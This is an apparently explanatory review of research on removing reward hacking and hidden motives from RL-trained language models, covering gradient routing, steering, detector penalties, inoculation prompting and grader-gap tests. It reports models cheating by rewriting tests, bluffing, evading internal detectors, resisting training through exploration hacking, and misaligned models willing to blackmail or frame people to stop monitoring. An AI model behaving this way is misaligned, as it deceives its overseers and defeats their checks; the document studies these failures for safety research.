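During training, a monitor checks each rollout for cheating. If it flags the rollout, the update changes only the forget adapter, at double strength. Otherwise the update changes both the forget adapter and the retain adapter. Flagged rollouts keep their full reward, so the reward doesn't favour cheating that escapes the monitor. The retain adapter also trains on its own, on separate tasks that don't allow cheating. After training, the developers delete the forget adapter.

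The main experiment used an 8-billion-parameter model and an arithmetic game in which the model also returned the code that tested its answer. Brief supervised training first brought the cheating rate to 4.7 per cent, and ordinary reinforcement learning then made cheating the usual behaviour. The monitor recognised only the most common trick, which was to replace the test with one that always passed.

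Penalising flagged rollouts eliminated that trick, but the model learned to remove a rule from the test instead, in about 26 per cent of answers. With gradient routing, the complete model used the detectable trick in up to 38 per cent of answers. After Ward and colleagues deleted the forget adapter, total cheating fell to 1.6 per cent, averaged over eight runs. The model then solved 79 per cent of problems in a version that made cheating impossible, up from 60 per cent before reinforcement learning. When both adapters learned from every rollout, deleting one left cheating at about 22 per cent, so routing was needed to reach the lower rate.

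Ward and colleagues also tested preventative steering, a method from the persona-vector work. Trainers add the unwanted trait's vector during training, so that training shifts the weights less towards the trait, and remove the vector afterwards. The resulting models still cheated on about 18 per cent of a separate set of programming problems, compared with 29 per cent after ordinary training and 1.4 per cent before training. They also solved only 36 per cent of those problems, compared with 60 per cent for the starting model.

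Imperfect routing can still help with narrowed sampling. Suppose the code reviewer admitted ignorance 10 per cent of the time before reinforcement learning and once in a million answers afterwards. If the forget adapter holds the whole change in the logit gap, deleting the adapter restores the 10 per cent rate. If it holds four fifths of the change, admissions rise to about 1 per cent. If it holds only half, they rise to about 0.03 per cent, which still gives roughly two mixed groups every three steps.

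However, gradient routing can't reinforce a behaviour that the full model never samples. In one small sorting task, the model tried to cheat even on prompts where cheating earned nothing. The intended solutions disappeared from the rollouts, so gradient routing could not teach them. A reward penalty did slightly better, because it made some honest solutions worth learning.

Narrowed sampling helped in the arithmetic game. The complete model had already learned the trick the monitor could detect, so other tricks offered little extra reward and did not emerge. Deleting the forget adapter therefore removed nearly all the cheating, even though the monitor recognised only one form of it.

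The adapters must be in place before the habit forms. If the code reviewer already bluffs, its trainers would have to retrain it from an earlier checkpoint with a monitor that recognises at least some unfounded verdicts.

Gradient routing for persona traits is still a proposal. It would send the part of each reinforcement-learning update that lies along known persona directions to a separate adapter, and the rest to the model's weights. Developers could see which tasks were changing the persona, then discard the adapter. Ward and colleagues mention a related experiment that used steering vectors to initialise two adapters, but it tried to isolate reward hacking rather than persona traits.

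### Side effects and incomplete directions

A steering vector can change behaviours that its makers did not intend to change. *Steering towards "automated grading" degrades alignment*, an early research update, describes a vector for Qwen3.6-27B built from pairs of prompts, in which one prompt said that a machine would grade the answer and the other said that a person would. Steering with this vector changed the model's rates of falsehood, reward hacking and violent action in safety tests. A vector for a code reviewer could have similar side effects if the examples of honest admissions used to build it mentioned human review more often than the examples of bluffs.

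A vector meant to make the reviewer honest might also change only its writing style, so that it sounds hesitant but gives the same verdicts. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) notes that earlier work on activations found persona and style entangled, and it compares its own directions with random ones.

One direction may also cover only part of a disposition. In OpenAI's experiments, steering GPT-4o with the toxic persona feature made it recommend more illegal acts but didn't make it less accurate. Steering with a sarcasm feature did increase factual errors. No misaligned model's pattern of misbehaviour matched any single feature.

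### Training against a detector

Developers can also base part of the reward on a measurement of the model's internals. *From Rebound to Remedy* scored rollouts along its shortcut direction and reduced the reward of those that scored above their group's average. The better of two versions of this penalty cut cheating to 24.9 and 15.1 per cent in the two models, well below the rates with steering.

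For the code reviewer, such a penalty could create differences in reward even in a group made up only of bluffs. But it would favour the bluffs that scored lowest on the detector, and these might be no closer to an admission.

With enough training, a model could learn to score low on an internal detector while still misbehaving. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (2026) cites work by Taufeeque and colleagues in which training against such a detector produced honesty in some cases and evasion in others. It also notes that many experiments run the detector on a frozen copy of the model. The model can then evade the detector only by changing its text. When the detector reads the model being trained, as it would in large-scale use, training can also change the activations the detector relies on.

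*From Rebound to Remedy* found that its shortcut direction hardly moved during reinforcement learning, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.99 to the original. However, the models in that comparison were trained without the penalty, so their training did not reward evading the detector. We still know the fall in cheating was real, because rewritten tests are easy to recognise in the output. Trainers have no such independent check on a disposition they can see only through the detector.

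## Does restoring the behaviour correct the goal?

Suppose one of these methods works, and the code reviewer now admits ignorance on nearly every program it can't check. It may do so because it aims to give accurate verdicts, or because it aims to please its graders and has learned that they like such admissions. Or it may follow a crude rule, such as writing "I can't check this" whenever the prompt contains no tests.

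In training, all three motives can produce the same answers and earn the same reward, but elsewhere their answers differ. A reviewer following the crude rule will bluff when a program comes with tests that miss the part in doubt. A reviewer that wants to please graders will bluff if it comes to believe they now prefer confidence. A reward that scores only answers can favour one motive over another only on prompts where their answers differ.

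### Searching over motives as well as actions

*Shaping the exploration of the motivation-space matters for AI safety* (Riché, Gillioz and colleagues, 2026) argues that reinforcement learning searches over a model's actions and also over why it acts and how it perceives itself while acting. The reward constrains the actions much more than the motives. The paper uses "motives" to mean high-level internal features, rather than feelings, that influence behaviour across many situations and describe the kind of character the model is playing.

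Their main example compares a model that is nice with one that is deceptively nice. Both act the same way during training, so a reward based on outcomes can hardly distinguish between them.

Riché and colleagues also see an opportunity in changing the model's motive. If trainers instead block an action that earns high reward, training pushes the model to find a way round the block, such as deception. Changing the motive leaves every high-reward action available, so it should create less of this pressure. They doubt that developers will do this work by default, because a model that finds good actions is just as capable whatever its motive.

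One commenter questioned the link with deception, since a deceptive model takes high-reward actions from a bad motive. The essay's reply was that the pressure to deceive comes from blocked rewards. That is a reason to avoid blocking rewards, but it doesn't show that a good motive would win against a deceptive one that earns just as much reward.

Another commenter objected that reinforcement learning can reward the reasoning behind an answer as well as the outcome, so different motives might earn different rewards. Others replied that a model could learn to write reasoning that only looks benevolent, and that training against a judge of its reasoning would encourage this. The objection narrows the argument because some motives will show in the reasoning, but the grader is still scoring text, and two motives can produce the same text.

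Motives of this kind may also not survive heavy reinforcement learning. One commenter imagined training a network from random weights with reinforcement learning alone until it matched today's models, and doubted that it would develop anything like a character. Riché and colleagues treat this as an open question, and concede that no existing experiment cleanly separates the effect of exploring motives from that of exploring actions. The most relevant result they cite is that training on correct outcomes can still increase cheating if the training data includes reasoning about exploits.

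### Equal rewards for different motives

Geodesic extended its toy model to include hidden motives. The policy picks motive k with probability wₖ, and the motive then sets the probability of each action a. A motive's average reward is

Rₖ = Σₐ P(a | k) r(a),

and the policy's average reward is the sum of wₖRₖ over all motives. This has the same form as the reward of an ordinary softmax policy, so training changes the shares of the motives just as it changed the shares of the actions in the simpler model.

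The model has three motives. The ineffective motive usually fails at the task, and the aligned motive usually succeeds. The misaligned motive succeeds exactly as often as the aligned one in training but usually fails outside training.

Suppose "usually" means 90 per cent of the time, and a success earns 1 and a failure 0. The table compares two models at the point where training has reduced the ineffective motive from 70 per cent to 1 per cent.

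| Starting share of aligned and misaligned motives | Success in training, start and end | Final share of aligned and misaligned motives | Final success elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% and 10% | 34% → 89% | 92.5% and 6.5% | 84% |
| 10% and 20% | 34% → 89% | 6.5% and 92.5% | 15% |

The two training curves are identical at every step because swapping the aligned and misaligned motives does not affect the reward. A developer who watched only those curves could not tell which model would fail elsewhere.

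More sampling would not help. These figures assume exact gradients, which is equivalent to unlimited samples, and the more likely motive still becomes more dominant, as Geodesic proved for equally rewarded actions. Natural policy gradient would remove the advantage of being common, but it would only keep the ratio of the two motives at its starting value. Extra samples can reveal a rare alternative that earns more, but here the reward doesn't depend on which motive produced the answer, so they provide no evidence that either motive is better.

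A small difference in reward would change this. Geodesic suggests that a scheming motive might earn slightly less in training because a schemer sometimes defects. Suppose the aligned motive earns 0.01 more than the misaligned one but starts with a 10 per cent share, against 90 per cent for the misaligned one. With a step size of 0.1, the two-behaviour formula gives equal shares after about 6,600 updates. Trainers could create such a difference by adding prompts on which the motives lead to different answers, provided they can think of such prompts and grade the answers correctly.

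Geodesic stresses that the toy model doesn't prove language models behave this way. The toy model assumes a fixed set of motives and a single task, and training in it can change only how common each motive is.

### Selecting a policy without changing it

In *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026) built a language model that behaves much like this toy model. They started with Gemma 3 1B, a small Google model, and a set of multiple-choice science questions. Each question appeared under one of two labels, "Distribution: A" or "Distribution: B".

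The model learned two policies, Alice and Bob, through SFT. Alice answers correctly under label A and refuses under label B, while Bob does the reverse. Every answer begins with the policy's name, which shows which one is active. After training on equal numbers of examples from each policy, the model used each about half the time, whatever the label.

They then applied reinforcement learning to questions under label A only, rewarding correct answers but not the name. The model came to answer as Alice almost every time. Averaged over five runs, its accuracy rose from 0.40 to 0.63 under label A and fell from 0.40 to 0 under label B. When they trained under label B instead, the model came to answer as Bob and the result was the opposite.

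The questions were identical under both labels, so the model had not lost the knowledge needed to answer them. The original Gemma model scored 65.1 per cent, close to the trained model's score under label A. Reinforcement learning had selected an existing policy, along with the refusals under label B.

Training can select among existing policies by making some more common, or it can change what a policy does in a given situation. Selection made Alice more common and left her refusals intact. If training had changed her instead, she might have learned to answer under both labels. For the code reviewer, selection might promote a policy that admits ignorance only on prompts that look like training prompts. The reviewer would then often admit ignorance in training but keep bluffing with real users.

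Unlike in the toy model, the reward in this experiment distinguished between the policies, because Bob earned nothing under label A. But it didn't constrain what Alice did under label B, since those prompts never appeared in training.

Adding new prompts as they arise may not be enough. In another experiment, Barzdukas and colleagues labelled questions with years and taught the model three policies for answering questions up to 2024, 2025 or 2026 and refusing later ones. The 2024 policy started with a share of 78 per cent. Reinforcement learning on 2025 questions raised the 2025 policy to 81 per cent, and further training on 2026 questions raised the 2026 policy to 96 per cent. Accuracy on 2027 questions stayed at zero because all three policies involved refusing them, so there was no better policy to select.

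The design is highly artificial. Each policy's output includes its name, the labels are explicit, and both policies were deliberately trained into the model with SFT. Barzdukas and colleagues relaxed some of these features one at a time. They saw the same pattern in three other models, the largest with 27 billion parameters, and when they replaced the labels with two different sets of questions. When they replaced the names with the language of the model's reasoning, selection was less complete, and the model sometimes still answered questions that the selected policy would refuse. They found it difficult to relax all these features together. The experiment therefore shows that selection can happen, but not how often it happens in ordinary training.

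### Changing which motive training reinforces

Inoculation prompting changes the apparent reason for an action without changing the action. Trainers add an instruction to the training prompts asking for the unwanted behaviour, then remove it when people use the model. Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) developed it for SFT in *Inoculation Prompting*. In their simplest example, every training answer is in Spanish and in capital letters. After training with the instruction "You always speak in Spanish", the model used capitals but still answered in English once the instruction was removed.

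One explanation is that the instruction already accounts for the Spanish, so training puts less pressure on the model to change its default language. The same idea could apply to motives. Suppose a faulty grader still rewards the code reviewer for bluffing. If the training prompt calls for a confident verdict on every program, the reviewer can bluff because it is following instructions. Training might then do less to strengthen a general willingness to deceive.

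Researchers at Anthropic tested this in reinforcement learning in 2025. Models that learned to cheat on coding tasks also began to misbehave in unrelated situations, an effect called emergent misalignment. A training prompt that described cheating as acceptable largely prevented the wider misbehaviour, although the models still cheated.

In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) reproduced the result with Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. They trained it on 103 coding problems with deliberately incorrect tests, so the model could pass only by cheating. They scored each trained model on ten measures of misalignment, including whether it would frame a colleague or blackmail someone to stop a monitoring system. Models that learned to cheat became clearly more misaligned without inoculation, but with it they scored about the same as models that never learned to cheat.

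This is some of the best evidence that the same rewarded action can strengthen different dispositions. But an earlier replication by Golechha, Black and Bloom at the UK AI Security Institute was inconclusive. Of the prompts they tried, one that asked the model to hack gave the highest average misalignment rate, but most rates were low and the error bars were fairly wide.

The motive-based explanation is also uncertain. Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), who developed the method independently, found that an instruction works better in training if it strongly elicits the unwanted trait beforehand. In a comment on *Inoculation prompting*, a post about the work, a contributor to the project wrote that the method probably doesn't work by making cheating count as obedience, which was the project's original assumption. On this view, the instruction makes the model behave worse than the training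 data, so training no longer strengthens a cheating character.

Riché and Warncke (2026), in *Conditionalization Confounds Inoculation Prompting Results*, propose a less interesting explanation for part of the effect of inoculation prompting. If every training prompt contains the same added sentence, even an arbitrary one, the model may learn to show the new behaviour only when that sentence is present. When they varied the wording, both wanted and unwanted traits appeared more often in the sentence's absence.

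This can't be the whole explanation. *Inoculation Prompting Composes With Alignment Pretraining* (2026) reports that strong inoculation cut emergent misalignment from about 7 per cent to 0.2 or 0.3 per cent in three 6.9-billion-parameter models. Instructions that elicited the bad trait protected the models more than placebo instructions did, and some of the protection remained when the instruction was present during testing.

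Inoculation also requires trainers to describe the unwanted behaviour. Mallen notes that general instructions worked well in Anthropic's on-policy training, while SFT needed quite specific ones, such as telling the model to write code that works only on the given test. Specific instructions help only if trainers know in advance how the model will cheat.

For a code reviewer that already bluffs, inoculation would come too late to bring back the missing admission, because it gives training no admissions to reinforce. It might still keep further rewarded bluffs from spreading into a wider disposition. A similar limit appeared in a sycophancy test, where a model had to reject a user's false claim and also give the right answer. *Why Inoculation Prompting Fails on Sycophancy* (2026) reports that inoculation mostly suppressed the bad behaviour and rarely led to a genuine correction.

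### Old behaviour behind new cues

Tan and colleagues found that related prompts could still bring out bad behaviour after inoculation, which suggests that inoculation had not removed the disposition behind it. Models inoculated with the instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant" behaved well by default after training on insecure code, but telling them "You are evil" easily brought out broad misbehaviour. Telling them that they write insecure code also brought it out to some extent.

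Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) found in *Conditional misalignment* that harmless prompts could have the same effect. Models trained on insecure code with the same inoculation gave misaligned answers when the system prompt called them "maximally truth-seeking". Neither the original model nor one trained on secure code did this.

In another test, they trained GPT-4.1 on answers that matched Adolf Hitler's biography. Without inoculation, the trained models gave their name as Hitler 31 per cent of the time when the question used the same format as the training data. When training included the inoculation "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character", seven of ten models did so in at most 1 per cent of answers. Adding that instruction during testing raised the rate to nearly 100 per cent. Even the opposite instruction, never to adopt unexpected characters, led the models to identify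 as Hitler in a substantial share of answers.

On-policy data reduced the problem in GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-V3.1 but not in Qwen3-32B. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on deliberately wrong trivia answers with an inoculation prompt. When they repeated the prompt during testing, GPT-4.1 gave misaligned answers to unrelated questions 11.6 per cent of the time if it had written the training answers itself, compared with 21.6 per cent if another model had written them. After training on its own answers, prompts with a similar or opposite meaning no longer had any observed effect. These experiments used SFT on filtered samples as a stand-in for reinforcement learning, so the rates under reinforcement learning could differ.

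The cues seem to work by putting the model into a state like its state during training. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) compared the model's internal states just before it answered and found that prompts brought back more of the suppressed behaviour when they produced states closer to those of inoculated training. This similarity predicted the effect better than similarity of wording or meaning did. The evidence is correlational and covers two behaviours in one family of models.

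Researchers have tried to separate the contexts that trigger misbehaviour more cleanly from those that don't. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) ties misbehaviour to a special token, aiming for the model to behave well whenever the token is absent. Related words still increased misbehaviour. In one set of tests, a cue about quarantine raised the misalignment score from 0.21 to 0.51. *Don't Inoculate Everything* (2026) uses the inoculation only on examples that contain the unwanted trait, and pairs clean examples with neutral, unrelated or contradictory prompts. *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) replaces the inoculation instruction with added weights that carry the trait, and reports fewer surprising triggers.

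### What each remedy can do to a motive

Supervised examples can favour one motive over another only if it predicts the examples better. Matched pairs of programs would count against a reviewer that always admits ignorance, but not against one that wants to please its graders, because a grader-pleasing reviewer would also give the right answer to both programs in a pair.

Testing a supervised repair therefore requires prompts that share features with the training that caused the fault. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on insecure code and then on 10,000 examples of helpful and harmless conversation. Misaligned answers almost disappeared from standard tests. When a prompt asked for answers in the form of a Python string, they appeared 0.41 per cent of the time, about ten times as often as without that request but still rarely, so the repair mostly worked. After a single training run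 that mixed good and bad examples, 20 per cent of them insecure code, the same request produced misaligned answers 22.3 per cent of the time, although standard tests showed almost none.

Trainers can also use SFT to teach the model a reason directly, but the reasons it then gives may be misleading. Jose and Stastny trained Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct on about 56,000 synthetic documents that described reward hacking as a useful way to find faults in training tasks. The model's answers then favoured hacking, even when challenged. But when reinforcement learning taught it to cheat, it became more misaligned than models not trained on the documents. Its misalignment scores ranged from 0.37 to 0.55 across runs, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for the others.

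The documents could shape later learning when they didn't conflict with an existing association. A model trained on documents that described reward hackers as preferring consequentialist ethics, which judges acts by their results, gave more consequentialist answers after it learned to cheat. Jose and Stastny suggest that pre-training had already linked cheating with bad character too strongly for their documents to break the link. A code reviewer might similarly learn to praise honesty while keeping whatever motive made it bluff.

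Wider exploration helps when motives lead to different rewarded answers and one of those answers is rare, but it can't separate motives that give the same answers. A novelty bonus based on hidden states might detect an unusual motive behind an ordinary admission, but it would favour any unusual motive, good or bad. Trainers could run the same training with several random seeds and compare the models on unfamiliar tasks. If models with equal training rewards behaved differently on those tasks, the reward did not determine something important about their behaviour. *Exploration Hacking* reported in 2026 that models can learn to avoid rewarded actions and so resist reinforcement learning. That avoidance is active, whereas the reviewer's admissions become rare through passive narrowing.

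Prompts give trainers more influence because trainers can use them to change the circumstances in which the model answers before training reinforces the answer, as recontextualization does. But if the code reviewer admits ignorance only because an instruction tells it to, training may strengthen obedience more than honesty. Trainers could test for this by telling the repaired reviewer that the user wants a firm answer. An obedient reviewer might bluff again, while one that aims to be accurate should still say what it can't check.

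Edits to the model's internals don't depend on the reward, so in principle they can separate two motives that lead to the same reward, but trainers have to find the motive first. A steering vector built by comparing admissions with bluffs will mostly capture the difference between those answers. To look for a motive, trainers would need examples that give the same answer for different reasons. Gradient routing has a similar limit, because a monitor that detects only bad answers can't separate good answers by their motive. Trainers should test the edited model on tasks unlike those used to find the direction or train the monitor.

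### Changing what the model believes about its grader

One motive, the wish to satisfy the grader, predicts that behaviour will change when the model's beliefs about the grader change. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, used this prediction to build a test. They train two copies of a model on synthetic documents that imply opposite facts. One copy learns that graders reward some feature f while another authority, such as the user, prefers its opposite. The other copy learns the reverse. The measure is

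grader gap = (rate of f when the grader prefers it) − (rate of f when the other authority prefers it).

The conflict between the two authorities matters because, if the documents stated only that graders like a certain style of code, a helpful model might adopt that style on the assumption that users would like it too.

Højmark and colleagues applied the test to checkpoints from a reinforcement-learning run of OpenAI's o3 without safety training. On choices of coding style, the gap tended to grow as training continued, while the model's preference for other authorities stayed near zero. Honesty followed a similar pattern. In one task, the model had to promise not to use a restricted tool that it needed to finish its work. The model's beliefs about what graders rewarded affected whether it kept the promise much more at the late checkpoint than at the early one.

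They also checked the measure on models with known dispositions. In a version of gpt-oss-120b trained to cheat, the average gap on one coding-style choice was 86 percentage points, compared with 33 in the original model. When they trained separate models to flatter the user, the grader or OpenAI's leadership, each model's largest gap on short Python tasks favoured the authority it had learned to flatter.

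One copy of the repaired code reviewer would train on documents in which graders reward admitting ignorance and users prefer confident verdicts. Another would train on documents with these preferences reversed. If only the first copy kept admitting ignorance, the repair probably taught the reviewer to satisfy its grader. If both did, that explanation would be less likely, provided separate questions showed that both copies had learned the documents' content.

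A small gap would not prove that the reviewer values accuracy, since a crude rule about missing tests would give the same result. If the gap were large, we still wouldn't know why the reviewer wants to satisfy its grader. Højmark and colleagues count a model as reward-seeking whether it wants approval for its own sake or to protect some other goal.
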